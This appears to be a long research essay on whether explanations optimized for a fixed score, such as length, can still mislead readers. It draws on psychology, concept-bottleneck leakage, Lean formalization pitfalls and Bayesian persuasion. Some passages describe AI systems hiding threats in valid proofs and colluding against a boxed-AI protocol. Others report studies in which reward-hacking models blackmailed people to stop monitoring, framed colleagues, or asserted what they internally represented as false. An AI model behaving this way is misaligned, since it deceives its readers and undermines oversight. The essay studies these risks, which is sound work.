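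The preference for simplicity also varies with the situation. Liquin and Lombrozo asked 544 adults to compare a simple explanation with a complex one. The preference was strongest when one or two causes had to account for two independent effects, as with Treda's symptoms. It was modest when the choice was between one cause and two that were jointly sufficient for a single effect, and it reversed in a third causal structure. They cite two other groups who also found that people sometimes prefer the more complex explanation.

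Brevity may make text less persuasive in other ways too. In the political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, persuasion was associated with making more factual claims, which a score that penalizes length would discourage. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge a statement truer when it is easier to read. Scores that reward common words and short sentences favor such statements, but a score that only counts symbols might produce dense text that readers find less believable.

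So r′ for brevity could be positive or negative, probably depending on what the system cuts. A wrong explanation may become more convincing if the system removes a second fault or an awkward measurement, and less convincing if it removes supporting detail. None of these psychology experiments used explanations that a machine had optimized for length, and most of Lombrozo's participants were students reading about imaginary diseases. An engineer who knows that amplifiers often have two faults at once might be harder to fool.

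### Pictures altered to fool machines

Research on images offers another test of whether optimization can influence people without using their reactions. An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly so that a computer misclassifies it. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photographs to fool ten image classifiers at once, for example by making them label a cat as a dog. They then showed the photographs to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each and asked which of two animals or vegetables they had seen.

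People made more mistakes on the altered photographs than on the originals. To check that this wasn't just because the changes made the pictures messier, the researchers flipped the pattern of changes upside down and added it to the same photograph. The flipped patterns almost never fooled the classifiers, and they caused fewer mistakes in people than the original patterns did. In another version, neither answer was correct. For example, someone might see an aeroplane altered to make a classifier label it a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the answer the alteration targeted more often than chance.

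The search that produced these changes used only the classifiers' outputs, never the reactions of the people in the experiment. But the classifiers had learned from photographs that people had labelled, so their outputs reflected some information about people. The researchers also put a layer in front of each classifier that blurred images roughly as the eye does. In an informal comparison, an altered cat looked less like a dog when they left out this layer or used fewer classifiers. The search therefore seems to have affected people more when the score matched human vision more closely.

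The effect on people was limited, and they generally weren't fooled when they had more time to look. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report that subtle alterations influence people as well as machines. However, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people agreed only weakly with the labels machines gave to adversarial images. Much of the agreement seemed to come from guesses based on superficial features such as colour, and agreement fell nearly to chance when the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and answers.

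A symbol count isn't trained on labelled photographs, so it can't pick up human perception in this way. A grammar checker or an automatic judge of meaning might, if it learned from human labels, even though nobody trained it to predict how readers react. Adding such a checker or judge to a length score could therefore raise r′ while the developer still thinks of the whole score as a fixed formula.

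## Can readers be misled by familiar words with altered meanings?

A plain list of words has no human labels to learn from, but readers still bring their own associations to each word, and a score that counts symbols doesn't check those associations. An output can therefore be short and easy to follow, yet mean something different from what readers think it means. It doesn't have to be persuasive to mislead them. The amplifier explanation that calls a half-open transistor a "switch" can mislead readers in this way.

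That explanation violates the definition of "switch". A system can also mislead people while following a definition exactly, if the definition differs from the word's ordinary meaning. Automatic checks can detect violations of a definition, but they help much less when the definition itself is not what readers expect.

### Concept values that carry more than their names

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that has to predict through a layer of human-named concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes a model with two parts, one that turns the input into a value for each concept and one that predicts the answer from those values. This design is meant to make predictions explainable. Raw accelerometer readings mean little to a doctor, but a diagnosis of Parkinson's disease based on "increased tremors" makes sense.

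Leakage occurs when a concept's value carries information that its name doesn't cover. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated an extreme case in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their model had to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the images, so the true value of both concepts was always "no", which can't distinguish odd digits from even ones. Without leakage, the model should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

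The leak was possible because the model gave each concept a probability instead of a plain yes or no. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it gets a slightly higher value. Here are some invented values:

| Digit | Value for "is a 4" | Rounded value | Odd or even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | No | Even |
| 6 | 0.01 | No | Even |
| 7 | 0.03 | No | Odd |
| 9 | 0.10 | No | Odd |

A predictor that outputs "odd" whenever the "is a 4" value is above 0.02 gets all four digits right, but a person reads all four values as confident noes. "Is a 4" has become a rough measure of the digit's shape, though its label hasn't changed.

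Nothing rewarded the model for this. Mahinpei and colleagues trained the concept part first, without reference to odd and even numbers, and the predictor later used whatever information was there. In another experiment they trained both parts together, which did reward leakage. The task was to determine whether at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the model had named concepts for only two of them. Those two agree half the time, which settles the answer. When they disagree, the third quantity decides it, and a guess is right half the time. The best possible accuracy from the true values of the two named concepts is therefore 75%. The model exceeded 90% because its values for those concepts also carried information about the third quantity. Adding a spare, unnamed slot for that information didn't reliably keep it out of the named ones.

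Words are therefore most likely to drift in meaning where the vocabulary has no word, or only a heavily penalized one, for something the system needs to express. A less penalized word with a related meaning takes on the extra meaning. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encoded the name of a basketball team in its value for "young", which helped it classify people as male. Leakage like this is hard to detect because the model's performance doesn't drop.

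Researchers now measure leakage directly. *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses this formula for each concept and averages the results:

leakage = max(0, [I(predicted concept; answer) − I(true concept; answer)] / H(answer))

H(answer) is the uncertainty about the answer in bits, and I is the number of bits by which knowing the concept reduces that uncertainty. In the invented table, the predicted values remove all the uncertainty about odd versus even, and the true values remove none, so the leakage is 1.

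Using the same measure, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found an average leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.108 for a probabilistic version, with one training run each. If a concept should reveal nothing about an evenly balanced yes-or-no answer, a leakage of about 0.107 is enough to raise the accuracy of a guess from 50% to 69%, assuming errors are equally common in both directions.

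Another model in the same comparison had almost no leakage, scoring only 0.0017, because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. Its concepts therefore don't explain its answers.

Rounding the values to yes or no helps. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) found that this brought accuracy back to about 50% on data where the concepts were uninformative by design. The symbols in a primitive set are already all-or-nothing, so they can't leak information through decimal values, but they can still carry it in combination. Mahinpei and colleagues created meaningless concepts by dividing their image data at random. One of these, used as a yes or no, predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 56% accuracy, but a hundred together reached 78%.

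The comparison with circuit explanations is imperfect, because a length score has no second part that learns to exploit altered meanings. A developer might add one, for example by rewarding explanations from which another program can rebuild the circuit. If that program trains together with the one writing the explanations, "switch" can come to mean whatever helps them earn the reward. It would be safer to write the rebuilding program in advance and have it apply every definition strictly. If an explanation then mislabeled a transistor in an amplifier, the program would rebuild the amplifier incorrectly and the explanation would lose its reward.

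### What a proof checker leaves out

In mathematics, Lean enforces the definitions in mathlib, a vocabulary that people wrote and reviewed. A system can't use "prime" loosely to save a few symbols, because Lean checks each use against the definition. But if somebody replaced "prime" with a random string of letters throughout the library, every proof would still pass. The names are for human readers, who tend to assume the words have their ordinary meanings.

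Division by zero is the best-known trap. In ordinary mathematics, 1/0 has no value. Lean's users find it awkward to work with functions that lack a value for some inputs, so the library gives such functions arbitrary "junk values" at those inputs and sets 1/0 to 0.

Lean defines any number divided by zero as zero, but this doesn't let anyone prove nonsense. A classic false proof that 1 = 2 starts from 1 × 0 = 2 × 0 and cancels the zeros. In Lean, dividing both sides by zero gives only 0 = 0, and the theorem that permits cancelling requires a nonzero number.

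The convention changes what some formulas mean. In *Division by zero; integrating non-integrable functions*, a discussion among Lean users, Boldt (2025) describes reading "a / b = 0" and concluding that a must be zero. Boldt writes that the possibility that b is zero "does not enter my mind". Experienced users replied that the alternatives are worse. One of them, Bhavik Mehta, agreed that reasonable-looking statements may not mean what they should. Lean would then accept a correct proof of a dubious statement.

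This nearly happened with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis says that, apart from the negative even numbers, every input at which the zeta function equals zero has real part ½. Zeta has no value at 1, but the version in the proof assistant Lean does, because its definition divides by zero there and Lean assigns a value to division by zero. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, recount that when Loeffler first announced a Lean statement of the hypothesis, it didn't exclude the input 1, a problem that Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg then noticed. If Lean's value at 1 had been zero, the formal "Riemann hypothesis" would have been false for a trivial reason. A long calculation showed that the value is about −0.98.

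Mathlib's current statement of the Riemann Hypothesis excludes the input 1. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with help from Anthropic's model Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. Torres reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof within about a day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Several independent programs checked it, and two tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement. The checks relied on experts in Lean and number theory having already vetted the statement's meaning.

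### The short part that people have to read

AI-written Lean proofs are hard to read even when they're much shorter than this one. This may be partly due to the code's purpose, since *Lean Census* (2026) found that one-off proofs by human experts have a similar structure. *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026) describes an AI proof that at first glance looked nothing like the argument in the paper it supported. The paper explains that Lean code is written for a type-checker, the program that verifies it, rather than to explain the proof to a reader.

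A reader who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can skip the unreadable proof and trust Lean to check it. The reader can still be misled by the theorem's statement, which is usually short and readable. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) measured a release of ten AI-generated proofs from OpenAI and found that the statements made up 0.263% of the Lean text. One disputed statement has 223 lines. Anyone who knows Lean can read them quickly, but judging whether they capture the intended conjecture takes several days and requires a specialist in that branch of mathematics who also reads Lean fluently.

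Buzzard's Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows that a false statement can look correct. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The post gives a two-line Lean version that says the same about "natural numbers". In Lean these include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a solution and the statement is false. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice the error, but many people who know the theorem would miss it.

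The post also looks at OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 mathematics papers. About 290 of the results came with Lean code, but in around 38 of those cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only one of the paper's corollaries. Anyone who hears that "the proof is checked in Lean" could easily believe that Lean has checked more than it has.

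Readers may prefer to rely on a prose version of the proof, but Lean doesn't check that either. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), human evaluators judged AI-assisted proofs that came in several formats. They found only 49% of the prose proofs correct when the accompanying Lean code contained no added assumptions or placeholders for missing steps, and 11% when it did.

A single word can change a problem. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, run by Google DeepMind. One concerns whether certain pieces of different sizes can cover a group without overlapping. (A group is a set with an operation such as addition, and a subgroup is a smaller group inside it.) The first version used the library's word "Partition", which sounds right. But when the pieces are subgroups, Lean's "Partition" only requires that they generate every element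 when combined, not that every element belongs to one of them.

On a clock with six hours, numbered 0 to 5, the subgroups {0, 3} and {0, 2, 4} are not a partition in the ordinary sense, because they leave out 1 and 5 and both contain 0. But they count as a "Partition" under Lean's definition, which allows them to share the 0, because together they generate the whole clock (3 + 4 comes round to 1, and 3 + 2 is 5). Since the two pieces have different sizes, they provide a trivial example for an open research problem. The collection's contributors replaced the word with a new definition based on ordinary unions.

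### How common are misstatements?

By the time of the paper, contributors to *Formal Conjectures* had fixed 291 statements that didn't faithfully capture the intended mathematics. Of these, 48% mistranslated the source, for example by leaving out a condition, and 35% missed a subtlety in how Lean represents things, as with "Partition". An audit of 100 statements from the collection found 14 unfaithful ones. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were still valid problems of at least the same difficulty, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended.

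In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, including 1,518 about possible division by zero. Most warnings only flag something to recheck, and the same problem can appear in several variants. But 398 came with a computer-checkable proof that something was wrong, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem.

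Weakened statements matter even when they are rare, because a system that searches for proofs will find the easy ones. Suppose 2% of a collection's open problems have a loophole that makes them trivial, and an AI can exploit all of these but solve only 1% of the properly stated problems. Out of 1,000 problems, it solves 20 through loopholes and about 10 legitimately, so two-thirds of its apparent successes are mistakes. This is Goodhart pressure again, applied to the wording of a problem. *Formal Conjectures* reports a similar pattern, in which maintainers who inspect the proofs and disproofs found by automated provers mainly discover faulty statements.

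### Why these errors are easier to fix

Nobody aimed these errors at readers. People chose 1/0 = 0 for convenience, and the choice surprises newcomers whatever their weaknesses. Knowledge of human psychology would not help a prover find more of these loopholes. Greater mathematical skill might, but a fixed collection contains a limited number of them. In the invented example, if the AI improves enough to solve 10% of the properly stated problems, it has 98 real successes and still only 20 false ones.

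Once somebody adds the missing condition or replaces the misleading word, the repair also benefits every later reader. A developer has no similar fix for engineers' tendency to relax when they read reassuring sentences.

People can also test a definition before they rely on it. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* write and prove small theorems that should hold if a definition means what its name suggests. Together with other basic facts about the definitions, these make up 36.4% of the collection. A test for "Partition" might check that every element belongs to one of the pieces, and the six-hour clock fails that test. In the discussion Boldt started, Sébastien Gouëzel recommended a similar habit for library theorems. If a formula could be true only because of a junk value, he recommended placing a companion theorem nearby to show when the quantities in the formula really exist.

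Attempting a proof is also a useful test, but it is better at catching slips that make a statement false than slips that make it too easy. A false statement has no correct proof, and an AI may find a disproof that exposes the mistake. When a slip makes the statement too easy, the proof succeeds and nothing appears wrong.

### Noticing that something needs a test

All these remedies depend on someone suspecting a problem. Readers look up unfamiliar symbols, but few look up familiar words like "partition" or "division". Loeffler knew the zeta function well enough to build it in Lean, but still announced a statement that depended on an unknown junk value.

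Software can flag some suspect statements, but it's better at spotting known pitfalls than errors of meaning. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked a GPT-5.2 model to compare formal statements with their originals, it caught 91% of the labelled errors. However, only 24% of its warnings were correct, so someone still had to sort through them. Both models they tested were particularly weak at spotting Lean code that misrepresented the intended mathematics.

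Human attention is also running short. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that mathlib has about 3,000 open proposals for changes and that reviewers are reluctant to read AI-generated ones because most are poor. Outside mathlib, AI systems already write both definitions and proofs. The Xena post describes a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list. The best evidence that the statement is correct is that the proof succeeded.

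Mathematicians at least have an official definition for every word and a community that looks for mistakes in those definitions. An engineer who reads "switch" in an explanation of an amplifier may have neither, and has no particular reason to ask what the word means.

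## What settles the choices that the score leaves open?

A writer can use every word in its official sense and still have a lot of freedom in how to explain something. Suppose a proof has twelve steps that don't depend on one another. There are 12! = 479,001,600 ways to order them. The proof is equally long in every order, so every order gets the same length score. Picking one takes log₂ 479,001,600, or about 28.8, bits of choice. Slack means choices like this one, among options with the same score.

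Names and comments leave more choices open. Gu and colleagues shortened Lean proofs using a token count that ignored comments and counted a long name the same as a short one. A comment can hold as much text as an essay, and a name of twenty letters can carry up to 94 bits of information.

A doubtful step probably gets a more careful check if it comes first than if it comes eleventh, though most readers won't care whether step 4 comes before step 7. A system whose goal was to get readers to accept the proof could move such a step later without losing any points. The 28.8 bits are nearly six times the 5 bits that Armstrong and O'Rourke supposed to be safe for an oracle's answer. How dangerous this is depends on what makes the choices.

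### A valid proof with a threat in it

Christiano (2010), in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, considered the worst case, a hostile AI far more intelligent than any human, which he imagined as a genie trapped in a bottle. Its owners want a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an automatic checker blocks anything that isn't a valid proof. He argued that the checker isn't enough, because a valid proof could also encode a threat that tricks its readers into giving the genie more influence.

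His remedy was to take away every choice except whether to supply a proof at all. The owners can summon as many genies as they like. Each genie cares most about escaping destruction, and release sends it to another world, where it can do no harm. The procedure has three steps:

1. Ask a genie for a proof one symbol long. The checker tells the owners only whether it received a valid proof. They release the genie if it did and destroy the genie if it didn't.
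2. Ask a new genie for a proof two symbols long, then another for three symbols, and so on until one succeeds.
3. Ask a new genie for a proof of that length that starts with 0. If the answer is no, the first symbol must be 1. Settle the remaining symbols one at a time in the same way.

Suppose the shortest valid proofs are 0110, 1001 and 1011. A genie can supply a proof that starts with 0, so the first symbol is 0. None starts with 00, so the second symbol is 1. None starts with 010, so the third is 1, and the last question gives 0110, the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs. A genie that would have preferred 1011 cannot choose it. One commenter described the danger as correct information with "all of its degrees of freedom besides correctness optimized against you", and the procedure removes those degrees of freedom.

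A genie can't fake a success, because the checker requires a proof. It can lie only by withholding a proof it has found, and the owners then destroy the genie. Christiano therefore concluded that the genies would be honest.

Commenters disagreed, because the genies can work together without communicating. Each knows the others are in the same position and reason the same way, so they can all settle on the same plan, such as producing the alphabetically first proof that contains a harmful message. If that proof is 1011, one genie withholds 0110 when the owners ask for a proof starting with 0, and another later withholds 1001. Both genies die, and the owners end up with 1011.

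Christiano first replied that no genie would make this sacrifice, since the others had nothing to offer worth dying for. The commenters answered that an escaped AI might reward the others or undo their punishment. Christiano came to accept that his argument needed a way to prove what a rational agent will do, which nobody had. He later added a note to the post saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all."

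The objection is to the genies' incentives, so it doesn't apply to a system that has no hidden message to send. Massalin's superoptimizer followed much the same rule as Christiano's procedure, trying the shortest candidates first. The search order broke ties between equally short programs, so nothing else could affect the choice.

Few systems can search every possible proof, but a developer can get part of the benefit by running each finished proof through an ordinary program that sorts independent steps, renames variables and deletes comments. This makes proofs harder to read, because readability depends largely on order, names and comments. For example, the program would delete the apologetic remarks that Tao values at the hard steps.

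### How much can one bit do?

A hostile writer would need very little slack. In the standard example, from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge regards a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal as equally bad, so she convicts whenever she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which tests to order, but must report the result honestly. The judge knows how the investigation works.

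With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect one, she convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that has two possible results, "guilty" and "innocent", and makes mistakes in only one direction. Suppose it reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for a fraction q of the innocent ones. After a "guilty" report, the probability of guilt is

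0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q).

The judge convicts as long as this is at least 0.5, which means that q can be as high as 3/7. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Report says "guilty" | Report says "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

The judge convicts 60 people, and half of them are innocent. She knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing, but convicting is still a reasonable response to each "guilty" report. The trick works because she would have acquitted the other 40 people anyway, so the prosecutor loses nothing by clearing them completely, and doing so makes the "guilty" report just convincing enough for her to convict.

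The judge also gains nothing from the investigation. She decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, the same number she would get by acquitting everyone. A stricter judge is harder to exploit. If she convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least t, and t is above 0.3, the prosecutor can get a conviction rate of at most 0.3/t. When t is 0.9, that maximum is 33%.

An AI could do the same thing with the order of an explanation. Suppose 30% of its circuit designs are sound, and an engineer builds any design she thinks is at least 50% likely to be sound. The AI can put a safety check at the beginning or the end of the explanation, a choice that takes one bit of slack and doesn't change the length score. If it puts the check first for every sound design and for 3/7 of the unsound ones, an engineer who has learned this pattern builds 60% of the designs, and half of those fail.

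To do this on purpose, the AI needs a reason to want acceptance. It also needs to know which designs are sound, how often the engineer expects designs to be sound, and how sure she has to be before she builds one. A frozen reader model rewards predicted acceptance and contains information about the engineer's threshold, while a symbol count does neither. If the AI chose the position of the check at random, the engineer would learn nothing from it and would reject every design.

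The knowledge could come from other sources, such as a record of what readers accepted. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who doesn't know how many defendants are guilty, only that the court convicts 40% of them. If the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely, the true share could be anything from 20% (each convicted defendant was only 50% likely to be guilty, and the rest were certainly innocent) to 70% (the convicted were certainly guilty, and the rest were 50% likely to be). So one acceptance rate narrows the range only a little. In *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026), the reader also has sources the sender can't see, and the sender can detect their effect only through what the reader does. An AI scored on length has no such evidence, because it never finds out what its readers did.

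The prosecutor also has to commit to an investigation before knowing how it will turn out. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) notes that language models usually give advice after seeing the relevant facts and can't bind themselves to a policy in advance. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that a sender who can commit gains at least as much as one who can't, so 60% is the upper limit in this example. An engineer who has read hundreds of explanations from the same unchanged model may know its tendencies well enough for the model to get close to that limit.

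### Accurate explanations that leave something out

The prosecutor's report has only two possible messages, but someone writing a longer explanation can also choose which true things to mention. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested how much that choice affects trust. They used data on about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a computer should use to predict who is risky to release. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the computer to use previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

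Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted. They also wrote three explanations of it as short lists of if-then rules. All three were accurate by the usual measure, which is how often the rules make the same prediction as the model. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to use it.

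| What the student saw | Agreement with the model | Students who trusted it |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and the two wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with only the two wanted facts | 98.2% | 88% |

Trust depended almost entirely on whether race and gender appeared. Each group had only about ten students, but the difference between 10% and 88% is too large to attribute to the small sample. The researchers had also warned everyone that the rules showed correlations, not causes.

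The misleading rules could be accurate because other facts about a defendant carry much of the same information as race. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that an explanation can mislead even when it agrees perfectly with the model. For example, two measurements might always be equal, though readers approve of only one. If the model uses the other and an explanation names the approved one, the explanation predicts every answer correctly but gives the wrong reason.

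Agreement is a fixed score, and these explanations scored almost the same on it. The version that mentioned race led by less than a percentage point, and a modest reward for brevity could have reversed that. But the researchers used their survey to find the version that fooled people. A search without data on the students might have left out race by chance, but nothing would have steered it toward doing so. *How do I fool you?* is therefore good evidence that the choices a fixed score leaves open can include a very misleading explanation, but weak evidence about how often optimizing that score would select one.

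Letting readers ask questions seemed to help. Six other students could request further explanations, for example of how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it. An engineer who can ask an AI what a particular transistor does could uncover an omission in a similar way, if she thinks to ask.

### Slack that nobody is trying to use

Something has to settle the order of the twelve steps even when the system has no wish to influence anyone. In a common training method, a model writes several answers to the same question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out how strongly this pushes a model towards one of two possible verdicts. The same arithmetic applies to two ways of ordering a proof:

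push = (n − 1) × h × (1 − h) × (s₁ − s₂)

Here n is the number of answers in the group, h is how often the model already uses the first order, and s₁ and s₂ are the average scores of the two orders. If both orders score the same, the push is zero. A model that puts its most impressive step first in 90% of proofs when training starts would still do so at the end if this push were the only influence. Where the score leaves a choice open, the model therefore mostly keeps the habits it started with, though training on other questions can change them.

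A model trained on human writing starts with human habits, which include sounding sure and citing authorities. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, gave 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve open language models. Some were base models, which have only learned to predict text. The others had gone through post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Post-training raised the rate of made-up citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for sources raised the rate by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models. Asking for a longer answer without sources had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

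Naboulsi also tested a scorer that used only surface features of the citations and didn't check whether the cited works existed. It rated the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they had more citations. A scorer like this gives real and invented citations the same credit, so the score leaves open whether a source exists.

The low rate of made-up citations in base models complicates the idea that human text causes them. Base models were trained on the same kind of text and had learned what a citation looks like, but they seldom made one up. The habit grew during post-training, perhaps because the people or models judging the answers preferred to see sources. Naboulsi says this is possible but unproven, since the models may have been following the instruction to cite something. Either way, a developer who trains a finished chatbot further on a symbol count starts with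 habits from its earlier training on what people like. Training on the new score removes those habits only where they take extra symbols.

A system that learned only from circuits or from its own search had no sales pitches to learn from, though it may still pick up some habits because people wrote the circuits and chose what to label. Its choices about order are more likely to follow the layout of the circuit or the order of the search. These choices can still confuse readers and will occasionally mislead them by chance.

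### Does the task or the feedback bring people in?

How much a system learns about people could depend on its task or on how developers train it. In a conversation with Garrabrant published in 2021, Shah began by arguing that the task matters most. A system that designs marketing campaigns has to understand people no matter how its developers score it, while one that works on physics doesn't, even if people provide the feedback.

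Garrabrant replied that feedback from people teaches a system more than the task requires. If people train a system to solve differential equations by checking how it reasons, it has to learn what they consider good reasoning, even though the equations have nothing to do with people. Shah accepted this and restated it as a difference between feedback on results and feedback on process. Feedback on results can be almost independent of people, because an equation's solution is right or wrong whoever checks it, but feedback on process probably depends on them, since nobody knows how to write down good reasoning without relying on human judgment.

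Shah then suggested, using made-up numbers, that feedback on the process might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten, but add only about 1% in a marketing system. If that's roughly right, the choice of score matters most for the systems that a fixed vocabulary is meant for. A system that designs circuits has few other reasons to learn about people, so a learned reader model could be its main source of information about them. Replacing the reader model with a symbol count would change very little about what a marketing system learns about people.

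They still disagreed about what to do. By then, Garrabrant wanted to avoid human models mainly because they make a system harder to oversee. Someone inspecting the system's internal activity might be able to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but would find it much harder to tell honest thinking about people from manipulative thinking. Shah was more optimistic and expected oversight to catch manipulation. Garrabrant granted that a system that gets feedback only on results might end up working in an alien way that is hard to understand. Shah worried more about scale, because a far more capable system might seek more resources, and learning about the outside world and the people in it would help it get them.

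Feedback on the process lets developers control the choices that a fixed score leaves open, but it does so by teaching the system what its overseers like. Garrabrant wasn't sure which risk was greater and wanted researchers to work on both.

### When the score pays for a bluff

In the cases so far, the choices that the score leaves open caused harm only when something settled them badly. But a fixed score can itself train a system to make false claims, if it rewards claims that it can't check. Bottman and Oblomkov gave language models short programs, half of which had a bug. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input that made the program fail, which a test could confirm, or answer "correct", which no test could fully confirm. The score therefore gave the same reward for "correct" whether or not the program had a bug.

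Suppose a model always receives reward b for answering "correct" and reward r for a working counterexample, and its counterexamples work with probability p. On a buggy program, the false answer "correct" earns b, while an honest attempt at a counterexample earns p × r on average. One of the models had a p of 0.735. If b and r are both 1, the false answer earns 1 and the honest attempt earns 0.735 on average, so training favours the false answer. The honest attempt earns more on average only if r is more than about 1.36 times b.

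This comparison predicted the results well. Bottman and Oblomkov tested seven set-ups with code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, and honesty never collapsed when p × r was greater than b. Below that point it usually collapsed, though some runs recovered because the models got better at finding real counterexamples in time. Raising r too far caused the opposite error. When p × r was three times b, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

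In one of the logic tasks, a simple detector could still recover the right answer from the model's internal activity after the model had stopped giving it. The score in that task included nothing about readers, yet the model learned to assert something that it represented internally as false. The detector that Wen and colleagues applied to their model did little better than guessing, so this kind of inspection may work for some misleading outputs and not others.

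### From gaming a score to deceiving people

Training on a flawed score can also affect how a model behaves on other tasks. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) cites 2025 work by Taylor and colleagues and by MacDiarmid and colleagues. In that work, models that had learned to game coding tasks later misbehaved in tasks very different from coding, for example by pretending to share their developers' aims.

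Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated this kind of experiment with an open Llama model. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and rewarded it for passing them. Once the model learned to cheat, it became more likely, in simulated scenarios, to blackmail someone to stop the installation of a monitoring system and to frame a colleague for breaking the law. Runs in which the model never learned to cheat showed no such increase.

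The score recorded only whether tests passed, so, like a symbol count, it contained no information about readers. How the model behaved elsewhere depended on what cheating meant to it. When the instructions during training said that gaming the tests was acceptable, the model cheated just as much but behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never cheated. Jose and Stastny explain the spread of bad behaviour by an association the model already had between cheating and other bad behaviour. Telling it in advance, through about 56,000 invented documents, that cheating was fine didn't break the association. The model said it approved of cheating, but became even more misaligned after learning to cheat.

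Beigi and colleagues suggest another way the effect could spread. Their models learned to predict what the scorer would accept before they began to cheat regularly, and when the researchers changed the scorer, the models looked for gaps in the new one. Models that were better at this tended to behave worse on unrelated tests. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a model from late in training was much more likely than an earlier version to adjust its honesty to what it believed the grader rewarded. A system that has learned to find what a symbol counter misses might later try to find what an engineer misses when reviewing its designs. Beigi and colleagues used only programs as scorers, so their experiment doesn't show how well the skill would carry over to people.

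The evidence on how far the damage goes is mixed. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to game their scores without becoming severely misaligned. Anthropic's *training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a large model trained on 80 tasks that its developers knew it could game. After training, it would take a long series of harmful actions to succeed at a task, but the researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or to gain reward beyond the current task.

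A length score with a strict checker offers fewer ways to game it than a set of wrong tests, and Jose and Stastny saw little misalignment when they repaired the tests. The amplifier explanation that is three symbols shorter because it calls a transistor a "switch" is still a small case of gaming. If the system that wrote it had read millions of stories about people who cut corners, it might learn from the shortcut that it is that kind of writer. A system trained only on circuits would have no such stories to connect the shortcut to, but nobody has yet compared the two.

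## Does the vocabulary stay free of reader psychology when people choose and revise it?

A length score doesn't measure how readers react, but people choose the words it counts. They tend to choose words their readers know, and they revise the list when the outputs look wrong. Both habits bring information about readers into the score. The risk of manipulation depends on how much of this information gets in and what it is about.

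### Short in which language?

The length of a description depends on the language, and the invariance theorem limits how much. The theorem applies to universal languages, which can express any computation, as ordinary programming languages can. Let K₁(x) and K₂(x) be the lengths in bits of the shortest descriptions of x in two such languages. Then there is a constant c, which depends on the languages but not on x, such that

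|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c for every x.

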